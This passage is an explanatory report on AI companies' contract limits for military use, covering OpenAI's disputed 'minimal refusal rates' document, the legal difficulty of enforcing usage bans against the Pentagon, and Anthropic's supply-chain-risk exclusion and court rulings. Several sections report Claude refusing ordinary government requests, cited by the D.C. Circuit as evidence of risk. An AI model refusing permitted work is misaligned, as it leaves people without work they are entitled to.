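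Shoker also complained more broadly that none of the leading companies has a coherent policy on military use, and that they keep their terms vague to preserve flexibility for their leaders. The motive is hard to prove, but vague terms do give leaders that flexibility. When the contract doesn't settle a case, someone at the company must decide whether to object, and in the known disputes the chief executive has made that decision rather than the safety team.

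### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

A usage term can also matter less than the model supplied under it. If a company trains a model to refuse very little, the model is less likely to resist requests that the contract forbids. Contract papers released in September 2026 caused a dispute about OpenAI for this reason.

The Intercept reported that the document defining OpenAI's mission models by their "minimal refusal rates" is labelled "P00003" and is an expanded version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement. A separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

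Other details suggested that the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, but retracted this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that the correct version would follow.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the department proposed it, OpenAI rejected it, and the department took it out before signing. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower, because it would also be true if the phrase had been in the February version and a later amendment had replaced it.

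The signed form doesn't disprove OpenAI's account. It identifies the agreement by version number, so the department could have removed the phrase and kept the number. But then the Pentagon would have released the wrong text in response to a request for final contracts, and its lawyer would have vouched for it. Such mistakes happen, and both parties to the contract now say one happened here. The 27 February amendment can't settle the matter, because the government blacked out the part on mission models.

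The meaning of the phrase is also open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought it probably referred to a model with few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model that doesn't refuse ordinary military questions, which is how Anthropic describes Claude Gov. The definition has no target rate and doesn't list the requests the model should stop refusing. OpenAI says it is not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, but a model that rarely refuses could still fit that description.

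Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research under secretary, promised The Intercept a full explanation of the error and then stopped replying. By early December 2026, neither the department nor OpenAI appeared to have published the correct version.

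## Whether a company could enforce the terms in law

Suppose a contract clearly bans using a company's model on purchased location records about people in the United States. A newspaper then reports, citing two unnamed officials, that an army command has been breaking the ban for three months. The command bought records from a data broker and used the model to work out who attends protests outside its bases. The company believes the report and wants the searches to stop.

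If the department refuses, the company needs evidence of the breach, a right to sue, a court that can hear the case and a remedy that ends the searches. It could have the first three and still not get the remedy.

### Proving the breach

The company can't read the command's prompts, so at first its only evidence is the newspaper article, and a court is unlikely to accept unnamed officials' statements as proof. In an ordinary lawsuit, the company could demand the records and question officers under oath. But these records are on a classified network, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security.

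The Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) describes two ways the case could proceed from there. In the first, which comes from *Reynolds* (1953), the court excludes the secret evidence and the trial continues without it. The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber test flight had asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court held that the Air Force could withhold it. An AI company in the widows' position would have to prove the searches without the logs, and would probably lose.

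The other outcome occurred in *General Dynamics* itself. In 1988 the Navy hired two companies to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for $4.8 billion. The project fell almost two years behind schedule and the department lost confidence in it. In January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies argued that the delay was excused because the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft.

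To test that defence, the trial court had to examine two other closely guarded stealth programmes. The government gave ten members of the companies' litigation team access to them, four at the most sensitive level. Witnesses still revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were authorised to know, and one deposition circulated for a month before security officials noticed the secrets in it. The Air Force then invoked the state secrets privilege, and the court ended the inquiry.

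The Supreme Court held unanimously that if secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence of this kind, neither side can obtain relief, and each keeps the money and property it held when the suit began. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover the further $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

In the location-data example, the company would bring the claim, and the government's defence would rest on secret information. The government might argue that the records all concerned people abroad, or that the company had agreed to an exception in a classified annex. If only secret files could settle the point, a court might again decline to decide and leave both sides where they stood. The company would then keep its fees, and the department would keep the model and could continue the searches.

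A judge might hesitate to let the government defeat a claim by keeping its own defence secret. The Supreme Court called its rule "the option of last resort" and left room to refine it. The rule also doesn't make every classified contract unenforceable, because a court can still decide the parts of a case that the secrets don't affect. A company could probably sue over an unpaid invoice, but it would have much more trouble with a dispute about what analysts typed into the model, because the whole case would be about secret material.

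### When an integrator holds the contract

A company that contracts directly with the department can at least claim that the department broke a promise to it, but many suppliers have no direct contract. Anthropic reached many of its users through Palantir, but according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the department also used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under the separate $200 million agreement. Anthropic could therefore have had a direct contract covering some analysts' work but not others'.

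As a rule, only a party to a government contract can sue the government for breaking it. A supplier that sells through an integrator usually has to persuade the integrator to bring the claim on its behalf. An integrator that earns most of its income from defence work would have little reason to take its main customer to court over another company's usage policy.

The supplier could instead sue the integrator under their agreement. An ordinary court would hear that case and could order the integrator to stop. But the supplier would have to show that the integrator had broken its own promise, for example by failing to pass the ban on to the department. The government could also intervene to assert the state secrets privilege, even though both parties were private companies.

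Some suppliers may be able to use a licence to have a claim against the government heard. Crowell & Moring's *Just Trust Me on This* (2024) describes a case in which the Food and Drug Administration bought a licence for Avue Technologies' software from an authorised reseller. The reseller's contract with the government incorporated Avue's user licence. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract cases, held that Avue's claim could be heard because Avue had plausibly alleged that it had a contract with the government through that licence. Avue still had to prove that the contract existed.

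An AI company would therefore do better to have its usage policy written into the integrator's government contract than to leave it in a private agreement. Suppliers have had less success in court when disputing purchases. Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai’s Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025) reported that the full Federal Circuit, in a split decision, found that an AI developer lacked standing to challenge an intelligence agency's refusal to consider its product. That case concerned who may contest a purchase, so it doesn't settle who may enforce a licence.

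### Finding a court for an other transaction agreement

Disputes over an ordinary procurement contract follow a well-known route under the Contract Disputes Act. The company first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. If the officer rejects the claim, the company can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In the example, the company would first have to ask a department official to find the department in breach.

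OpenAI's agreement appears to fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which covers procurement contracts. HigherGov lists the 2025 award as a prototype other transaction agreement, which is not a procurement contract, and the contract papers show that the classified deployment was added later as an amendment to it. The parties to such an agreement have to write their own disputes procedure, and OpenAI has not published the one it accepted.

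If that procedure fails, the company may not know which court to go to. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) found very little precedent on claims under other transaction agreements. The decision most favourable to companies came a year earlier, in *Spectre Corporation v. United States*. The Court of Federal Claims declined to dismiss a $47 million claim that the government had broken a Space Act Agreement, a form of other transaction, and a related licence. Morrison Foerster (2017), another law firm, noted that the court had never before held that damages were available for breaching such an agreement. The firm also thought the short opinion, which dealt only with the arguments the parties had raised, was a weak precedent.

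*Spectre* lasted another eight years. The company could take its claim to court, but in August 2025 the court rejected it without a trial, after treating it much like any other contract dispute, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

In a dispute summarised by JD Supra, a legal news service, the government argued that the Court of Federal Claims had no jurisdiction over any dispute about an other transaction agreement, and that it was "conceivable" that no court did. McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, calls disputes over the performance of these agreements a "jurisdictional black hole". She proposes requiring a clause that entitles the company to money if the government breaks the agreement, which would give the Court of Federal Claims jurisdiction over the claim.

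The law is clearer on disputes about who should win an agreement. In *Raytheon Co. v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims confirmed that it could hear challenges to the award of certain defence research and prototype agreements (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, 2026) still described a "legal gray zone" around such challenges. *Raytheon* offers little help to a company that already has its agreement and objects to how the department uses the model.

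A company could reasonably argue, based on *Spectre*, that the Court of Federal Claims can hear its case. The government would probably contest this, and the dispute might last longer than the model stays in use.

### Why the usual remedy is money

The United States can be sued only where it has consented. The main consent for contract claims is the Tucker Act, which lets the Court of Federal Claims award money. The court can issue injunctions in disputes over contract awards, but it has no general power to order the army to stop using a product in a way the contract forbids. McDowell's clause would not change this because it would only guarantee that there was money to claim.

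Federal district courts can order agencies to stop unlawful conduct, but they generally refuse when the claim is really that the government broke a contract. To get such an order, a company would need a right that comes from a statute or the Constitution. Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion fit this pattern. In its appeal, Anthropic relied on a supply chain statute and its constitutional rights, and accepted that the department "may choose its contractors" and "negotiate its contract terms". It did not ask the judges to enforce its usage policy.

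The protesters in the example might have constitutional claims if they learned of the searches. A win for them could stop the project even though the company could not. But many uses the contract forbids are lawful, and those are the uses the company wanted a contract term to prevent.

Damages are also a poor fit for this kind of breach. They normally compensate for a loss, and the company may not have lost any money on the prompts, since the department may have paid full price for them. The company could point to customers who left after reading the article, but it would have to prove that they left because of the searches. The people whose movements the command traced suffered the more obvious harm, and the company can't claim damages for that.

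### What Bitmanagement got for 429,567 copies

Copyright law lets an owner sue over unauthorised copying without having a contract with the copier. Against a private company, the owner could also ask for an injunction. Against the government, section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code allows only a claim for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. Patent owners face a similar limit. The section also covers contractors that infringe while working for the government with its consent, so suing the integrator wouldn't necessarily avoid this limit.

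The Federal Circuit's decision in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) shows what such a claim can be worth. Bitmanagement, a German company, made software that displayed three-dimensional images of naval bases. In 2008 it supplied the Navy, through a reseller, with licences for 100 specific computers. In 2012 the two sides switched to an arrangement that let the Navy install the program on any number of computers but allowed only 20 people to use it at once. The Navy agreed to enforce the cap with a tracking program called Flexera.

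Starting in 2013, the Navy installed Bitmanagement's software across its network, eventually on more than 429,000 computers. Flexera, the program meant to limit the number of simultaneous users, did not work as intended, so nothing enforced the cap. Bitmanagement sued in 2016. It initially sought $600 million, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

According to Justia's *Bitmanagement Software GMBH v. United States* (2021), the Navy won the first trial because the court found that the Navy's dealings with Bitmanagement had given it an implied licence to make the copies. The Federal Circuit agreed that there was a licence, but held that it was conditional on tracking use with Flexera. The Navy had not met that condition, so its copying was infringement. If the tracking requirement had been only a promise, Bitmanagement would have had to sue for breach of contract instead.

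Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, a total of $85,913,400. The court awarded $154,400, less than 0.2% of the claim, plus an amount for the delay. It based the sum on the licence it thought the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, before the infringement began. It concluded that the Navy would have bought licences for 597 individual users at $200 each and 100 floating licences at $350 each. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

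Bitmanagement was partly responsible for the low figure. It insisted on payment for every copy and offered no alternative calculation based on use. It was also in a weak bargaining position in 2013, when it was selling few licences and its revenue was falling by about half each year. A leading AI company could show that its licences were worth far more.

The larger difficulty for an AI company is that the court's imaginary negotiation assumes the two sides would have agreed on a price, while a company that prohibits a use wants to refuse permission at any price. If the market price for analysing location records is the ordinary fee, and the department has already paid it, the company may be owed nothing more. The Federal Circuit compared the government's position in these cases to that of someone who takes a compulsory licence. For a safety team, this means the department can use the model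 in a prohibited way and pay for it afterwards.

An AI company would also have to fit its complaint into copyright law, which mainly controls copying. An army command might run thousands of forbidden searches on a single authorised copy of a model. The contract could make the right to run that copy conditional on obeying the ban, but the company would still have to persuade a court that breaking the ban made the copy infringing. Bitmanagement did not have to make such an unusual argument, because the Navy had installed its program on hundreds of thousands of machines.

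The case is more encouraging about incomplete records, because judges can make reasonable estimates when the infringer's records are poor. The Navy produced usage logs for only two of the three years and had not tracked use outside one platform. The court filled in the missing year with the highest annual figure it had, 224 users. However, the court made its estimates after deciding that the Navy had infringed, and the logs contained no state secrets. Wilson (2025), in *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, concluded from the case that software suppliers should negotiate carefully and make sure they can enforce what they negotiate.

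### Terms that don't survive federal law

A company may lose some of its usual protections when it sells to the government. Federal agencies generally buy commercial software under the seller's standard licence, but only so far as the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. For example, an agency usually can't agree to cover the company's legal costs without limit, because federal law forbids it to promise money that Congress has not provided.

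A ban on a particular use is different, because an agency can agree to limits that the law doesn't impose. The location-data ban would probably be enforceable if the department had negotiated it and put it in the signed agreement. A ban that appeared only on the company's website would be much easier to override, because the contract could give the department broader rights or rank its own terms above the supplier's.

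A company can lose its usual right to cut off a customer when that customer is the government. For example, under a rule the General Services Administration adopted in 2018 for commercial software agreements, a supplier may not suspend or revoke an agency's rights unless the government contract allows it. A supplier that suspects a breach has to pursue a legal claim and keep fulfilling the contract in the meantime. The rule doesn't govern the Pentagon's direct agreements with AI companies.

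### Ending the contract

A company can stop serving a customer without a court order. OpenAI gives termination as its response to a breach: "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." OpenAI added that it did not expect this to happen. It has not published the termination clause, so outsiders can't tell how serious a violation must be, whether the department gets time to correct it, or who decides whether it occurred.

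Under general contract law, one side can stop performing if the other commits a material breach, meaning one that defeats an important purpose of the agreement. The company in the example would argue that the ban was a central condition of the deal. The department might reply that one command had misused the model while thousands of other users had obeyed the rules. If the company ended the contract and a court later disagreed, the company would be the one in default.

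The A-12 case shows how costly a finding of default could be. The companies had spent $3.88 billion on the aircraft and been paid $2.68 billion. After the Navy declared them in default, they faced a demand to return half of that payment, and the litigation was still going twenty years later. The sums in an AI agreement would be smaller, but executives would take a similar risk on much weaker evidence, perhaps only a newspaper article and a refusal to comment.

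The government rarely has to take that risk, because its contracts normally let it terminate for convenience, which means ending the work without accusing the contractor of a breach. According to the Supreme Court, the government then usually pays the contractor's costs so far, the reasonable expenses of closing down and a reasonable profit on the completed work. The contractor doesn't get the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. The ordinary procurement rules that Anthropic cited in its appeal also let an agency order changes or pause the work.

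Other transaction agreements don't include these rights automatically, so a company could negotiate a right to leave for any reason after 30 or 60 days' notice. This would be worth more than a right to terminate for breach, because the company wouldn't have to prove a breach to use it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or xAI has such a right for its work on a classified network. The department would have reason to object, since a supplier might leave during a war.

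### Taking back an installed model

Even a valid termination might not remove the model. Anthropic cannot reach or shut down the copy of Claude that the department runs, so it would have to rely on the department to delete that copy. If the department kept using it, Anthropic could claim that the licence had ended and the use was now infringement. Under Section 1498, that claim would again go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the remedy would be a payment.

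OpenAI may be better placed, because it says it runs the safeguards around a model that stays in the cloud. If its staff also control the service that answers requests, they could in principle turn it off. But a contract that follows the June 2026 presidential memorandum would give OpenAI the right to terminate the contract without permission to turn off the service.

The company's practical leverage is that it can withhold the next model, stop fixing faults and call back its engineers. An installed model would keep working without its maker, but it would fall behind newer ones. An analyst who only needs to sort location records might not notice for a year, but a cyber unit that depends on the newest capabilities would notice much sooner.

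### Whether the company may stop work during a dispute

The company might prefer to suspend the service while it investigates, without ending the contract. But the standard disputes clause in ordinary federal contracts requires the contractor to keep working while a claim is pending. In the clause's basic form, this duty applies to disputes that can be settled under one of the contract's own clauses. An alternative form, available for work vital to national security, extends the duty to other disputes connected with the contract, including many claims of breach. A company bound by the alternative form might have to keep supplying the model to the unit it suspects.

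An other transaction agreement contains such a duty only if the parties include one. Otherwise, the general rule about material breach would apply, and the company would face the same risk of being wrong.

A narrower response would be to change the software. OpenAI's service terms, as included in a reseller's federal contract, allow it to update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, on thirty days' written notice. Under terms like these, the company could add a filter that blocked bulk location searches. The government would then have to decide whether to stay, whereas usually the company has to object to something the government has already done.

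OpenAI has not said whether its classified agreement contains anything similar. Its claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards suggests that it does, but the June memorandum suggests otherwise. If OpenAI has that discretion in practice, it is a more useful remedy than any lawsuit, because the company could stop one kind of search without withdrawing the model from everyone else.

### How terms can work without a lawsuit

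People mostly keep to contracts, even though most contracts never reach a court. In the example, the command's lawyer might read the ban before the project started and advise against the project. The lawyer could do this without thinking the company would win a case, simply because the department had signed the agreement and the commander would rather not explain a breach to a superior. A cautious official can cite a clear term, but not a company's general statement of values.

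The department's behaviour is good evidence that terms matter in this way. It spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two restrictions and ordered that its future AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Officials would have had little reason to fight over the restrictions if they had expected to ignore them. They also objected in principle to a supplier setting limits on the military, so the dispute doesn't prove that every unit would have obeyed.

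Internal compliance works best when the terms are plain. A department lawyer can easily apply a ban on analysing purchased location data. If the lawyer must instead decide whether tracking was "intentional", they can find a way to approve the project, and may be under pressure from the department to do so. The company may never learn what advice the command received.

Reputation adds some pressure. OpenAI secured further contract language on surveillance within days of a public backlash, although as far as outsiders know, this didn't change how the military behaved. A breach can embarrass the department only if someone finds out about it, and journalists and members of Congress can't easily accuse a unit of breaking terms they have never read. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, sent in July, US senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about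 contractual guardrails".

A company may have the most leverage at renewal. The department wants each new generation of models, so a company that suspected a breach could ask for an explanation before delivering the next one, without having to meet a court's standard of proof. But in the A-12 case, the Supreme Court expected the prospect of repeat business to restrain contractors, who have a "strong incentive to behave" so as not to lose the next big contract. An AI company that presses a complaint also risks losing its next contract, and the department now has several other suppliers.

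The treatment of Anthropic made complaining riskier. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in Anthropic's appeal, argued that the department had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security. The groups warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. If enough good suppliers stayed away, the department would have a reason to honour its agreements. But a company deciding whether to complain about the location searches can't count on the others to stay away, and some of them would gladly take over the contract.

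## What happened when Anthropic kept its restrictions

Of the four frontier companies, only Anthropic is known to have refused the department's "all lawful uses" terms and to have kept refusing after the threats began. It defended two restrictions, one against lethal autonomous warfare and the other against mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, both had already applied to the department's use of Claude for two years, during which Anthropic gained its Top Secret facility clearance and its government customers praised the product. The department had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

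### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions, and talks over these two followed. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts over the winter, and the court described the exchanges as polite. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Both sides had practical reasons and reasons of principle. Anthropic had doubts about Claude's reliability and about surveillance law, and it said that giving up limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He also held that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", decide what the armed forces do.

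The argument became public in January, when Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the use of AI for repression within democracies, and Hegseth dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in his AI strategy. The publicity later mattered in court because the California case depended on whether the government had reacted to Anthropic's terms or to its criticism.

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the model being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. At the end of the meeting, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners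 and every other agency.

Hegseth also said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. The court later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

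Compulsion would be worse for a safety team than exclusion, because the company would have to supply the government without its limits instead of losing it as a customer. The government never carried out this threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a company to supply a model on terms it had rejected. Compulsion would probably work better against a contract clause than against a refusal trained into the model, because engineers would have to be willing to train a new version without the refusal.

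Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### The ban

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

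In the same posts, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The memorandum included the claims about back doors that the government later abandoned. But to explain how Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" negotiation to an "unacceptable" threat, it listed things the company had said, not faults in the software. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked (in Michael's telling) for an approval role in operations, criticised the department in the press and questioned a use of Claude during an operation.

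Agencies complied within hours or days. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The disputed deal was worth at most $200 million, so most of the estimated loss would come from other business.

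### Two statutes and two courts

The defence department used two laws to exclude Anthropic. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers the department's national security systems. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified military networks on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Just Security, a site on national security law, called this authority "tailored" and argued that Hegseth's statements went far beyond it.

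The other law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is wider because it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and covers, besides sabotage and malicious functions, the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. An agency head who makes the required finding can bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. Both laws require a written determination that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

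Anthropic had to go to two courts because the 2018 Act sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days from the notice to file. On 9 March, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 exclusion and sued in the Northern District of California over the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's instruction to contractors.

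The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acted first. Its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, which Judge Rita Lin issued on 26 March, suspended all three measures while the case continued. The order neither required the department to use Claude nor prevented it from switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

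Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other exclusion. The court denied the request on 8 April but put the case on a fast schedule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced much of the order, which called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

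From April, civilian agencies could use Claude again and contractors could do business with Anthropic, but the department's own exclusion remained in force, and that was the restriction that mattered for classified military work.

### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, without a trial. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The private talks had been cordial, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The ban came the day after Amodei's public statement, and the posts announcing it attacked the company's "arrogance" and "ideology".

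The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin answered that by then the government's stated fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. Signing on 27 February could not have removed that risk, so Lin reasoned that the refusal to sign could not explain the ban.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk. At a hearing, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models, the point the department had got most wrong.

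She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not contract terms that a supplier states openly. The department also did not follow the required procedure. In its papers, it repeated the phrase about less intrusive measures but did not discuss any. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

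The judgment protected Anthropic from punishment for insisting on the two restrictions, but it did not oblige anyone to accept them. It left the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason for telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic or for stopping civilian agencies from using Claude.

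### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the 2018 Act covers.

The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude. The judges noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also relied on the dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. In their view, this left the department unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended".

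On the constitutional claims, the judges held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They found the process fair because the department had promptly told the company its reasons and then let it contest them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that enforces its restrictions openly does not present a supply chain risk under the Act. At the argument in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios.

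### May the government treat a safety restriction as a security risk?

The two courts considered largely the same events and gave different answers.

| Point | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert acts such as sabotage | Also manipulation without a bad motive |
| Openly stated limits in a contract | Not a risk, even if they make the department distrust the supplier | Can contribute to a risk, if a dispute over them leaves the department unsure of the model |
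| Claude's past refusals of government requests | A service problem that Anthropic fixed | Evidence of the risk |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| When notice was due | Before the designation | Promptly afterwards was enough |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. A supplier that negotiates openly is hard to describe as an adversary engaged in subversion, but "any person" and "manipulate" could more easily cover one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, which here are sabotage, malicious functions and the theft of data. But Congress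 had the narrower wording of section 3252 available in 2018 and chose broader wording.

Lin and the D.C. majority disagreed over the facts, and the statutes don't explain why. Lin treated the prompts refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the executive's question about an operation, as small problems the parties had already settled. The D.C. majority saw refused requests and a dispute over an operation as reasons for a commander to doubt the tool.

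Both readings are defensible, but the majority's reasoning has a gap. The disputed restrictions were purely contractual, while the refusals that worried the D.C. judges came from training. Anthropic could have signed the department's terms on 27 February and delivered the same model with the same trained refusals, so signing would not have removed any security risk those refusals posed.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to other companies. The majority cited Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons as an example of a built-in restriction, and the other leading developers have similar safeguards. The control OpenAI claims over its safety stack arguably gives it more power to disrupt a military task than Anthropic ever had. CCIA warned that the decision lets more kinds of supplier conduct count as a risk and leaves contractors less certain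 of their position. Before excluding a company, an agency head would still have to find that doing so was necessary, so the companies are protected mostly by the government not wanting to exclude them.

For now, the government has the stronger position in any future dispute. An agency that wants to exclude a supplier over a safety restriction can use section 4713 instead of section 3252. Any challenge would then go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September decision is the precedent. At the argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a department that dislikes a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The ruling also lets the department bar its contractors from using the model in their work for it.

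### Claude during the phase-out

The military could keep using Claude for months after the ban, even though Hegseth had declared the model a threat. In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about the start of September. During this period, The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran.

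Some parts of the government took up new Anthropic products. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos, its newest model, for defensive cybersecurity work, and gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around the same time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of Defense, so if the reports are right, one part of the department was deploying a new Anthropic model within weeks of the order to remove the old ones. The court did not say whether the deployments were on classified networks or how they fitted with the exclusion.

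Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic's contracts were cancelled. A case summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket says that the department cancelled them after the March notice. But in the California case, the government argued during the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The two statements may refer to different agreements.

Michael estimated in September that about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Claude after Hegseth's six months had expired. The department expected to move the rest by October, but no public statement appears to confirm that it did. The delay suggests that Claude was hard to replace, though it may also reflect how slowly the department approves new software for secret networks.

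### Appeals and talks up to December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could build on.

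Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. If a higher court reversed it, Anthropic would also lose its protection against the wider ban. If the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic, the department could still decline to buy Claude.

Michael's "very close" email of 4 March is the last public sign that a deal on the two restrictions was near. The later talks about Mythos concerned cybersecurity and other joint work. By early December neither side had announced a new agreement for classified use.

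### What Anthropic's refusal changed

Anthropic kept its power to approve or refuse a deal. Nobody forced it to sign, and it kept both restrictions. But by refusing, Anthropic could control only what it sold. By May the department had agreements with seven other suppliers for its classified networks, so a military unit that wanted to do something Anthropic prohibited could, after some delay, ask for another supplier's model.

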